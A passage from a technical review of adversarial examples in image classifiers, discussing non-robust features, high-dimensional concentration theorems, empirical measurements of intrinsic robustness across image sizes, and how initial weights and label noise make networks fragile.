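The bracketed part comes from the visible pictures with their wrong labels. The other part comes from the perturbations and always has the sign that the first network would give. With random targets, the bracketed contributions mostly cancel. For a test image that weakly resembles many training images, the perturbation part is larger than the bracketed part by a factor that grows as √N, which is about 100, up to a constant, for 10,000 training images. The wrong labels matter most for a test image that closely resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest.

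This explains how the random-target experiment could work, but not the permuted-label experiment. With two classes, permuting the labels means flipping every one, so the images and the perturbations push the classifier in opposite directions. If all the weights are equal and the images have length R, the perturbations outweigh the images only when ε exceeds roughly R/√N, and the theorem applies only to smaller values of ε. To cover flipped labels, the paper must also assume that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features, which is much of what the permuted-label experiment was meant to test.

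The theory doesn't require the perturbation to contain brittle features. It would also apply to a network that compares images by their visible shapes, as long as the training images met the theory's conditions. It therefore doesn't show whether photographs contain useful patterns that people can't see.

### Do networks classify with the directions that fool them?

To test what a network relies on without training a second one, researchers can remove parts of the images and check whether the network still works. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) did this in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, before the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They first found directions in input space along which a network's decision boundary curves strongly, on average over many images. Moving an image along these directions easily changes its label, while even large moves along the flattest directions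 hardly affect the network's scores.

Then they kept only each image's components along a chosen set of directions and gave the result to the network. Relatively few of the strongly curved directions were often enough to recover most of its accuracy, while the same number of flat directions did much worse. They found the same pattern when they collected the smallest label-flipping changes for many images and ranked the directions these changes share. An attack confined to directions that matter little for classification needed much larger changes to succeed.

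This is evidence against the idea, suggested by boundary tilting, that networks are sensitive mainly along useless directions. Accuracy was also nearly the same on training and test images when the researchers kept only the most sensitive directions. The gap grew as they added less sensitive directions, so the networks seemed to overfit mostly along those.

The networks respond surprisingly simply along these directions. In one CIFAR-10 network, a pattern resembling scattered gashes changed "bird" to "frog", whether the researchers added or subtracted it. The "frog" score rose with the pattern's strength in much the same way for most images, regardless of what else they contained. This would explain why a single universal perturbation can fool a network on most photographs, and why the network tends to put the altered photographs into the same few classes.

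If a classifier's accuracy and vulnerability come from the same directions, removing those directions should reduce both. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.1%. Adversarial changes made for the original network altered 41.65% of the labels, down from 100%. When the same changes were made ten times larger, still only about 2% of the average image's norm, they altered 88.3%. The blurring itself altered some of these labels, so the 41.65% and 88.3% figures slightly overstate the attack's success.

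Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite this kind of evidence for the view that networks mainly exploit simple, brittle features. It supports the claim that networks rely on the sensitive directions, but these sets of directions are broad and also contain much of the visible object. In the researchers' examples, attacks became most effective once the chosen directions captured enough of the picture for a person to recognize it. A network could use the visible part to classify and still be sensitive to an invisible part in the same set. The permuted-label experiment separates the two parts better, because its perturbations have to overcome the visible content.

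### Other ways of learning from the same images

If useful non-robust features are in the data, we might expect other learning methods to find them too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to different crops and recolourings of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. To test what each network had learned, the researchers froze it and trained a linear classifier, with labels, on its internal features.

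They applied all four methods to images matched to an ordinary supervised network's features, like the control set in Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment. They divided each method's accuracy with these images by its accuracy with normal photographs, and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for images matched to a robust network's features. The original paper, which used only supervised training, found almost no difference, with ratios of 0.823 and 0.854.

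Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and not "real" features, but self-supervised methods might score badly here for another reason. Each altered image is still a clear photograph, usually of a different class from its label, with a perturbation of at most 0.5 in L2. Training without labels does little to make a network pick up the perturbation instead of the content of the photograph. For example, a network trained to fill in hidden patches only has to get the pixels roughly right, and such a small perturbation barely affects that.

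A reverse test avoids much of this problem. The researchers extracted non-robust features from self-supervised networks, starting from random noise so that no visible object would compete with them. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy when another contrastive network trained on them. Supervised training on the same images, which uses the labels, reached only 18.71%, and the other two methods reached 10.09% and 13.66%, where guessing would give 10%. The exception was masked image modelling, whose features worked about as well for contrastive learning (21.65%) as for masked image modelling itself (22.19%).

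Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classifier lowered it to 0.78%. Part of this gap came from how they set up the attack, since a simpler one that pushed the network's internal features away from their original values lowered accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the separation between methods isn't absolute.

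These results are compatible with the permuted-label experiment, in which the perturbations helped to classify photographs that neither network had seen. But they count against the stronger claim that the features are a property of photographs that any good learner would find. How a network learns seems to affect which of the many predictive patterns it uses, and shared training methods may explain some of the transfer that Ilyas and colleagues attributed to shared data.

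Li and colleagues found a similar dependence on training when they re-examined the images that make ordinary networks more robust. Without data augmentation, a network trained on these images had a robust accuracy of 8.24% for an L2 budget of 0.5. Adding random flips and crops of the same images raised this to 19.49%. Accuracy without an attack rose much less, from 77.82% to 81.79%.

### Predictive patterns that the method helps to create

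In the philosophy of science, an artefact is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or method interacts with the thing it measures, so it is neither random noise nor a plain fact about the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, though the horn itself hasn't changed. The drop would mislead someone who doesn't know about the Doppler effect, but anyone who does can use it to work out the train's speed.

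A mathematical example is closer to what a classifier does. Adding up smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from low to high, but the sum always overshoots near the jump. More waves squeeze the overshoot closer to the jump but never remove it. The overshoot is predictive because it reliably shows where the jump is, but it gives the wrong height for the signal there.

Non-robust features could predict labels on new photographs, as the permuted-label experiment requires, and still depend on the learning method, as Li and colleagues found. The choice between World 1 and World 2 would then be less strict, because a feature could be useful and yet partly a product of the network.

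One way to look for artefacts is triangulation. Sociologists who can't fully trust any single method study the same question in several independent ways and put more trust in answers that recur. Li and colleagues' comparison of four learning methods is a test of this kind, and the non-robust features mostly failed it. The result depends on the choice of methods, though, because a real pattern could fail if some of them can't detect it, just as people miss colour differences in plumage that many birds can see.

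Showing that non-robust features are artefacts would not settle whether a classifier should use them. An overshoot at each jump in an electrical recording of the heart might help a doctor time the beats, but it could cause a serious mistake if the doctor needs the voltage to set a pacemaker. Researchers traced a checkerboard pattern in the output of image generators to one operation in the network, and could then reduce it by changing that operation. A comparable explanation of non-robust features would have to identify which choices in a classifier's design or training produce them.

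## High-dimensional geometry: the theorems and whether real images satisfy them

In 2018 several groups proved that, in some high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to a misclassified point or to one with a different label, whatever classifier is used. These theorems seem to rule out removing adversarial examples through better design or training. Each theorem assumes something about how the data are distributed, so its relevance to image classifiers depends on whether photographs are distributed that way.

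### Almost everything is near the equator

The theorems rest on a fact about high-dimensional spaces that is easiest to see on a sphere. On a globe of radius 1, the southern half and everything within 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), one half and everything within 0.1 of it cover all but about one part in 70 million.

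Nearly every point on a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions is very close to the equator, because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in size, and a point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. This holds for any equator, since any two opposite points can serve as the poles.

Among all sets covering half the sphere, a half sphere grows the least when we add all points within a given distance of the set. This result is an isoperimetric inequality. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any set that is not very small, a property called concentration of measure.

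This applies to a classifier in two ways. If the set is the points the classifier gets wrong, most points are close to a mistake (the error-region definition). If the set is all the points not labelled "cat", most points labelled "cat" are close to losing that label (the prediction-change definition). A perfect classifier makes no mistakes, so only the second version applies to it.

### Two concentric spheres

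Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the first version on an artificial problem. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify the sphere. Measuring the point's distance from the centre would always give the right answer.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors while keeping each point on its own sphere, so that its true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

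Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For n = 500 and an accuracy of 99%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would mean cutting the error rate from one in 100 to fewer than two in a million. The researchers trained 60 networks, with three architectures and various amounts of data, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit. Given how often these networks erred, their errors were about as far away as they could be.

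The limit applies only if the network makes some errors, and on this problem a network can avoid them entirely. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, set by 500 coefficients. The network is perfect if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 ended up in that range and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most of the coefficients ended up outside the range. That network still made no errors on 20 million random points, because it adds up hundreds of terms and the coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small.

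Even when the ellipsoid network started from a perfect solution, ordinary training produced adversarial examples after 1,000 steps. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly.

They then checked whether a similar limit could explain the results on MNIST. They found a set containing 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a classifier with about the same error rate to have errors five times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere result and concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

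### Beyond the sphere

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument needs no particular shape. For any space with a distance and a probability distribution, they use the concentration function:

α(b) = the largest share of the space that can lie further than b from a set covering at least half of it

A space is concentrated if α(b) falls quickly as b grows. The theorem is that if a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs are within b of an error.

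Suppose, for contradiction, that at most half of the inputs are within b of an error. The remaining inputs, S, cover at least half the space, so by the definition of the concentration function α, at most α(b) of the space is further than b from S. The errors take up more than α(b) of the space, so at least one error is within b of a point in S. This contradicts the definition of S, which contains only points further than b from every error. So more than half of the inputs are within b of an error, and using the concentration function again shows that nearly all inputs are near one.

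The theorem implies that if a classifier gets 1% of points wrong on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, at least 99% of all points on the sphere lie within about 0.10 of a misclassified point. The theorem also covers inputs made of independent parts, with distance measured by how many parts change. If each input has 10,000 independent values and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, then 99% of inputs can be turned into misclassified ones by changing at most 304 well-chosen values.

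But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images form a concentrated space. Diochnos and colleagues, who proved a similar limit for random strings of bits, say plainly that such results don't cover the distributions that produce images. (An inequality of the same family, applied to random weights instead of images, underlies the theorem on convolutional networks by Daniely.)

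Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to get closer to photographs. They assumed that a generator makes every image by taking d random numbers, each from a bell curve, and transforming them smoothly. Here smooth can mean that a change of size s in the random numbers changes the image by at most L·s. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose label some change of size η can flip is at least

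1 − √(π/2) · exp( −η² / (2L²) )

For η = 2L this is 83%. Images are typically about √d long if we scale them to match the random numbers, so a change of 2L is relatively small when d is large and L is not. The generator could also have made the altered image, and the theorem holds for any classifier, including a perfect one.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial changes for most images. This could explain why adversarial changes transfer between networks, even if non-robust features play no part. But the proof shows only that a shared change exists, not that an attacker who can see only one network would find it.

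When applied to a CIFAR-10 generator that takes 100 random numbers as input, the main theorem guarantees that a change of at most 10% of the image's length flips the label for a quarter of the images. An attack on a standard network needed a change of 0.02%, and one on an adversarially trained network needed 0.2%. The theorem therefore allows classifiers at least 50 times more robust than either network, so something else must explain why such small changes flip their labels.

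Much of the gap comes from images that the generator would never make. When Fawzi and colleagues searched only among images it could make, flipping the standard network's label took a change of 0.59% instead of 0.02%. They proved that a classifier can keep at least half of this larger distance if it first replaces each input with the closest image the generator can make. This would make the standard network about 15 times more robust if it could reliably find the closest image.

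If people mislabel a picture only after large changes, the theorem implies that natural images can't come from a very smooth generator with very many random numbers. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that a generator that treats each class separately may avoid the theorem's limit on robustness, because the combined generator can jump between classes. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) proves a limit on robustness for generators of this kind and evaluates it on models of MNIST and ImageNet.

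### A bound for images in a cube

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) worked directly in this cube in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They needed two assumptions about the class they were studying. The classifier must give its label to no more than half of the cube, and the density of its images must never exceed some number U, where a density of 1 means images spread evenly over the whole cube. Then the probability that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε is

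P ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, but as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out, the proof gives −πε².)

The proof starts with the points that don't get the class's label. They fill at least half of the cube, so nearly all of the cube is within ε of them. Points safe from attack must be in the remaining volume, which is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the density of the class is at most U, the share of its images in that region is at most U times the region's volume.

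For U = 1 and ε = 1, the leftover volume is 0.0432/6.28 = 0.0069, so P is at least 99.3%. A total change of 1 is very small for a large image. Over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet crop, it is a root-mean-square change of 1/√150,528 = 0.0026 per value, or about 0.66 of a step on the 0–255 scale. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is 4.6 steps.

Many of the failures in this example are ordinary mistakes. With U = 1, the class fills the whole cube evenly, but the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to it, so at least half of the class's images are mislabeled even without an attack. For the classifier to label every image in the class correctly, U must be at least 2. With U = 2, P is still at least 98.6%.

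Larger values of U weaken the guarantee much more. At ε = 1 the formula guarantees nothing once U passes 145, and U can grow very quickly with dimension. If each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet crop could use only 99.99% of its range, the available volume would shrink to 0.9999^150,528 of the original, about 3 parts in 10 million. A class confined to that volume has a U of more than 3 million, so the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 2. Real images are far more restricted than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

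The guarantee also depends on the norm. For L∞ the simple formula is the same, except that ε is the largest change to any one value. At the usual budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative lower bound on the attacker's success rate even for U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version for classes that occupy a small part of the cube, but they also show that some sets grow almost this slowly, so the L∞ result can't be made much stronger. In theory, changes to only a few values are more dangerous. With U = 2, an attacker who can change any 950 of the 150,528 values succeeds on at least 99% of images.

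Shafahi and colleagues showed that more pixels don't always mean less robustness. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible robustness, measured in L2, is exactly b times larger for the enlarged digits. To prove that it is at least b times larger, they shrink the large image by averaging each block and then use a classifier for small images. Averaging divides the L2 size of any change by at least b, so an attacker has to make a change at least b times as large.

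Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks were more fragile on enlarged digits, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem, and doubling the width of the images doubled the L2 change needed to fool them. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than those for 56 × 56 digits, although the images have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to CIFAR-10 images being more varied and filling more of the cube.

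### Measuring concentration in real images

One way to test these theorems on real data is to look for a set of images that grows only slightly when nearby images are added to it. If 5% of images can be mistakes while only slightly more than 5% are mistakes or lie near one, concentration doesn't force a classifier with 5% error to be fragile. The intrinsic robustness of the data is the best robustness that any classifier with at least a given error rate could have.

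*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) describes a search for an error set with few images near it. The method groups the most densely packed images into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error set. On CIFAR-10 test images, the best set it found contained 5.94% of the images, and 18.13% were within 8/255 of it in L∞. For an L2 distance of 0.49, the best set contained 5.14% of the images, and 5.83% were within that distance.

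When the error rate was raised to roughly match that of Mądry and colleagues' robust network, 29.21% of CIFAR-10 images were near the error set, while attacks on the network itself succeeded on 52.96%. For MNIST the two figures were much closer, 8.28% and 10.70%, which might suggest that the MNIST network was already nearly as robust as the data allowed.

The search can miss better sets, so these figures are lower bounds on intrinsic robustness. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched instead among half spaces, each of which contains everything on one side of a flat cut. This raised the estimate for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 82% to over 93%. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench is below 74%.

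Their theory for bell-shaped data helps to explain why a flat cut works so well. If an error set contains a share p of the data, the share within an L2 distance of ε is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ )

where σ is the standard deviation in the direction in which the data vary most. With p = 5% and ε = 0.5, the share grows to 99.96% if σ is 0.1, but only to 5.5% if σ is 10. So concentration is a problem when the data vary little in every direction. If they vary a lot in even one direction, a cut across that direction can put the errors at one end, far from most of the data. Gilmer and colleagues used the same kind of cut for MNIST, in which a few directions account for much of the variation.

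Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on the benchmarks they tested. This seems right about these theorems, but it doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier with 93% robust accuracy. Each error set is a region of input space, and a classifier with that error set would have to be correct everywhere outside it. Real mistakes are also more likely on ambiguous pictures than on one side of a boundary chosen for convenience. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) accounts for this by adding a requirement on how uncertain the labels in the error set are.

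### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer uses a property they call concentration, which is confusing because it works against the concentration of measure in the earlier theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localisation. A class is localised if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of its images and has a volume of at most

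C · exp(−nε)

for some constant C. The volume must therefore shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

Localisation is necessary for robustness. If all images fit in a ball of radius 1, and some classifier has an error of at most δ under any L2 attack of size up to ε, then at least one class must be localised, with C equal to the volume that gets that class's label. Within the region that gets that label, only images more than ε from the edge are safe from attack, so this core must contain nearly all of the class. But in high dimensions the core has only a tiny fraction of the region's volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. The region that a classifier assigns to a class can therefore be far larger than the part of it that the class's images occupy.

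Localisation is sufficient when the classes are also separated. Without separation, two classes could occupy the same small region, and no classifier could tell them apart. Suppose each class k has a set Sₖ that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images are within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then a classifier exists whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. It labels everything within ε of Sₖ as k and resolves the few overlaps. Yang and colleagues' nearest-class rule works in much the same way when the classes don't overlap at all.

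Pal and colleagues built an example on a sphere to show how this avoids the earlier theorems. The first class surrounds a fixed point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the two classes, and an attacker who can move points by 0.01 can change the classification of only the outer tenth of the first class. Nearly all of the second class is about a quarter of the way around the sphere from P, so concentration of measure protects it. The bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved for spheres gives no useful limit on robustness here, because the density of the first class has no upper limit near P.

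Since people recognize photographs robustly, Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localised. This inference depends on how robust human vision is, which nobody has tested by using the gradients of a person's own visual system to search for small changes that fool them. Their theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists but gives no general way to find one, so it is compatible with results showing that robust classifiers can be hard to learn.

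### The same pictures at different sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether photographs are localised and whether larger images are easier to attack. For the second question, they shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side rather than comparing MNIST with ImageNet, whose pictures differ in content as well as size.

They used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each one. For each dataset and size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways, for a total of 192 networks: ordinary training, adversarial training, and ordinary training with either JPEG compression or denoising applied to the images first.

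To measure localisation, they drew a box around the images of each class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

A λ of 0 means the box has the same volume as the whole cube. A λ of 0.80 means it has the same volume as a cube with sides of e^(−0.80), or about 0.45.

| Average λ per class | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
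|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

With such values, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative for small changes. If all of a class's images are in the box, U must be at least e^(nλ), so the bound is informative only when the mean squared change per pixel value is greater than about λ/π. For λ = 0.80, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.5, which is half of the full brightness range and enough to turn any picture plain grey. For λ = 2.91, it is 0.96, nearly the difference between black and white.

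The volume estimate is rough. Calculating it requires more images than dimensions, or the box's volume comes out as zero. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made about 30,000 variants by flipping, cropping, filtering and otherwise altering them. They couldn't do this for larger images, so λ is available only up to 96 pixels, while the attacks go up to 400.

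Even if all 30,000 variants were independent, a new image would on average fall outside the box in nearly two of the 27,648 directions, so the box doesn't reliably contain the class. Having barely more images than directions also makes the box's thinnest sides look too thin, which accounts for some of the rise in λ. For independent bell-shaped data, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ between 32 and 96 pixels, while the observed rise for VegSeed was 2.1. The effect could be larger here because the variants come from so few originals.

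These problems make the exact values of λ doubtful, but the bound would be uninformative even if the estimates were far too high. For the most robust VegSeed network at 64 pixels, the bound is informative only if λ is below about 0.002, and the estimate is 1.82. The sufficient condition also requires the classes to be well separated. The study didn't measure this, which the researchers consider generally intractable for real images.

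### Larger images and smaller changes

With the theorems silent, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked all 192 networks. For each one, they recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. These are the results for the most robust network at each size, along with the total L2 change, which is the square root of n times the mean squared change:

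| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Total L2 change, 64 pixels | Total L2 change, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell in all three datasets. For VegSeed, the root-mean-square change fell from 6.6 to 1.7 steps out of 255. The total L2 change rose, however, because a 400×400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one, while the mean squared change fell only 15-fold. Larger images are therefore easier to attack if the change is measured per value, but harder if it is measured by total L2.

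The change per value is closer to what a person would notice than the total (L2) change is. If we enlarge a picture together with the faint pattern an attacker has added, it looks much the same and the change per value stays the same, but the total grows in proportion to the width. At the same change per value, the total for VegSeed would have grown from 2.9 at 64 pixels to about 18 at 400. It reached only 4.6, so the attacker needs a fainter pattern on the larger picture. Using the same L2 budget for images of every size would still make the larger ones appear slightly more robust.

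Some of the VegSeed decline comes from comparing different networks. The most robust network was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels and an adversarially trained ResNet50 at the other sizes. For ResNet50 alone, the mean squared change fell by a factor of less than 6, from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵. The adversarial training may also have favoured small images. It used at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every image size, so if each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual, the total change to a training image had an L2 length of at most 2. A change of that length alters each pixel much less, on average, in a large image than in a small one.

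But ordinarily trained networks show the decline too. For ResNet50 on Food-30, the mean squared change fell from 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.72 × 10⁻⁶. The networks for larger images were generally more accurate on unaltered images, so they could still be more accurate than the networks for smaller images when the attacker's changes were extremely small.

The attacker can also choose which wrong label the classifier gives, with little extra change to the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, under assumptions like those of Shafahi and colleagues, aiming for a particular class adds a fixed amount to the L2 change, however many dimensions there are. This amount is about 0.93 for 15 classes that each get an equal share of the cube. Localised images break these assumptions, so the experiments matter more. For VegSeed at 64 pixels, the mean squared change needed for a chosen label was 3.8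 times that needed for any wrong label. At 400 pixels, it was 2.3 times. For ResynthDB, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9.

The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the images or the networks. One of their results suggests that the number of network inputs does not fully explain it. The classifiers based on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, first resize every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so their network always receives the same number of values. Yet on VegSeed, the mean squared change needed to fool the ordinarily trained CLIP classifier fell 10-fold as picture size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. Larger pictures contain finer detail, which gives classifiers more patterns to use and attackers more to alter. The decline was also steepest for ResynthDB, where the classes probably differ in subtle traces left by the generators.

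The averaging step in Shafahi and colleagues' proof gives a stronger reason to doubt that geometry forces the decline. One could average a 400-pixel VegSeed photograph down to 64 pixels and give it to the robust 64-pixel network. Averaging shrinks the attacker's L2 change at least 6.25-fold, so fooling this combination would take an L2 change of about 18 to the large photograph. The most robust network trained directly on the large photographs could withstand only about a quarter of that. The combination would lose whatever accuracy depends on fine detail, but it shows that a classifier for large images can be much more robust than the networks trained on them directly.

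## What training leaves undetermined

One view is that training doesn't find much more robust classifiers, if they are possible, because the training images leave too much undecided. The images fix the labels at thousands of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a vast number of different networks label all those points correctly. Which of these networks training produces depends on the random starting weights, errors in the labels, the number of images and the path gradient descent takes.

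### Weights that training never changes

Suppose all the training images lie in a flat slice of input space, a k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional whole. A linear classifier gives image x the score w·x, and the labels y are +1 and −1. With the usual logistic loss, one step of gradient descent is

w ← w + η · average of [ yᵢ xᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ w·xᵢ)) ]

where η is the step size. The update is a weighted sum of training images, so it lies in the slice too. Training therefore never changes the part of w that points out of the slice, which keeps its random starting value. New images from the slice have nothing in those directions, so the leftover weights don't affect accuracy. An attacker, however, can move an image out of the slice.

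If n = 3,072, k = 20 and the starting weights have typical size 1/√n, the leftover part has 3,052 components and a length of √(3,052/3,072), or 0.997. Suppose the two classes are near opposite points in the slice, each at distance 10 from the natural boundary halfway between them. When training has brought the scores to +3 and −3 (about 95% confidence), the learned part of w has a length of only 0.3. The boundary is then 3/√(0.3² + 0.997²) = 2.9 away instead of 10, and the shortest path to it runs almost entirely out of the slice. A random change of the same length would typically move the score by about 0.05.

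Longer training moves the boundary farther away, but slowly. With a step size of 0.01, the score reaches 3 after about 20 steps and 10 after about 22,000, when the boundary is 7.1 away. If all weights started at zero, the boundary would be 10 away throughout training. The initial weights are therefore a second possible cause of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, one that doesn't involve overfitting.

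Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They trained only the hidden layer's weights. Each unit's update is again a weighted sum of training images, so each unit keeps its random weights outside the slice. At any image in the slice, the part of the score's gradient that points out of the slice almost certainly has a length of at least

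√( share of units active × share of dimensions outside the slice / 2 )

A unit is active if its input isn't negative. With half the units active and the dimensions above, the length is at least 0.50 and at most 1.00.

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that the label flips, because units switch on and off as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore also combined the leftover weights of all the units into a single direction. A large enough change along it flips the label of any image in the slice. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For n = 3,072 and k = 20, their conditions allow at most eight hidden units. If a quarter of the units are active and push towards the wrong label, the change needed to guarantee a flip can be as large as 45 times the score, while an image with values of about 1 has a length of only 55. The theorem is more informative for very large n, where the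 length of an image grows much faster than the scores at which training effectively stops.

Two simple measures reduce the leftover weights. One is to start with smaller weights, since the gradient out of the slice is proportional to their initial size. The other is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, for some small λ. Nothing counteracts this shrinkage outside the slice, so with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the leftover weights halve about every 14,000 steps.

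Melamed and colleagues tested the first measure on MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions of variation. They trained three-layer networks with progressively smaller starting weights in the first layer, then used PGD to search for changes to 200 images that would flip the label. With smaller starting weights, unrestricted attacks needed larger changes, as did attacks limited to directions leading out of the slice. Smaller weights made almost no difference to attacks confined to the slice.

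### On and off the data manifold

Researchers more often picture real photographs on a curved surface, called the data manifold, that has fewer dimensions than the input space, since the photographs don't lie in a flat slice. An on-manifold change turns one plausible image into another, while an off-manifold change produces an image that the data would never contain. Stutz, Hein and Schiele have studied such changes experimentally in nonlinear networks. In Kindermans and Staats's artificial visual task, most adversarial errors disappeared once the altered images had to be possible ones, which suggests that much of the sensitivity is to off-manifold changes.

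How well the flat slice approximates photographs depends on what training does in the directions where photographs vary little. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 contain the remaining 5%, so training still adjusts the weights there. It may leave some of the weights' random starting values in place, and it may also pick up faint patterns that predict the label. The proof covers only the leftover starting values.

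Leftover weights could help to explain universal perturbations but, like the random weights of untrained networks, they can't explain transfer.

### Fitting mislabelled images

Errors in the training labels can also make a network fragile, even when the right rule is simple and robust. Nakkiran built a dataset of CIFAR-sized images that are either all white (pixel values of +1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value and the wrong label on 10% of the images. A linear rule that adds up the pixel values identifies the colour perfectly, even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9.

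He trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value then flipped its label for almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fragility also required both wrong labels and pixel noise. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, so the network could not treat the mislabelled ones differently.

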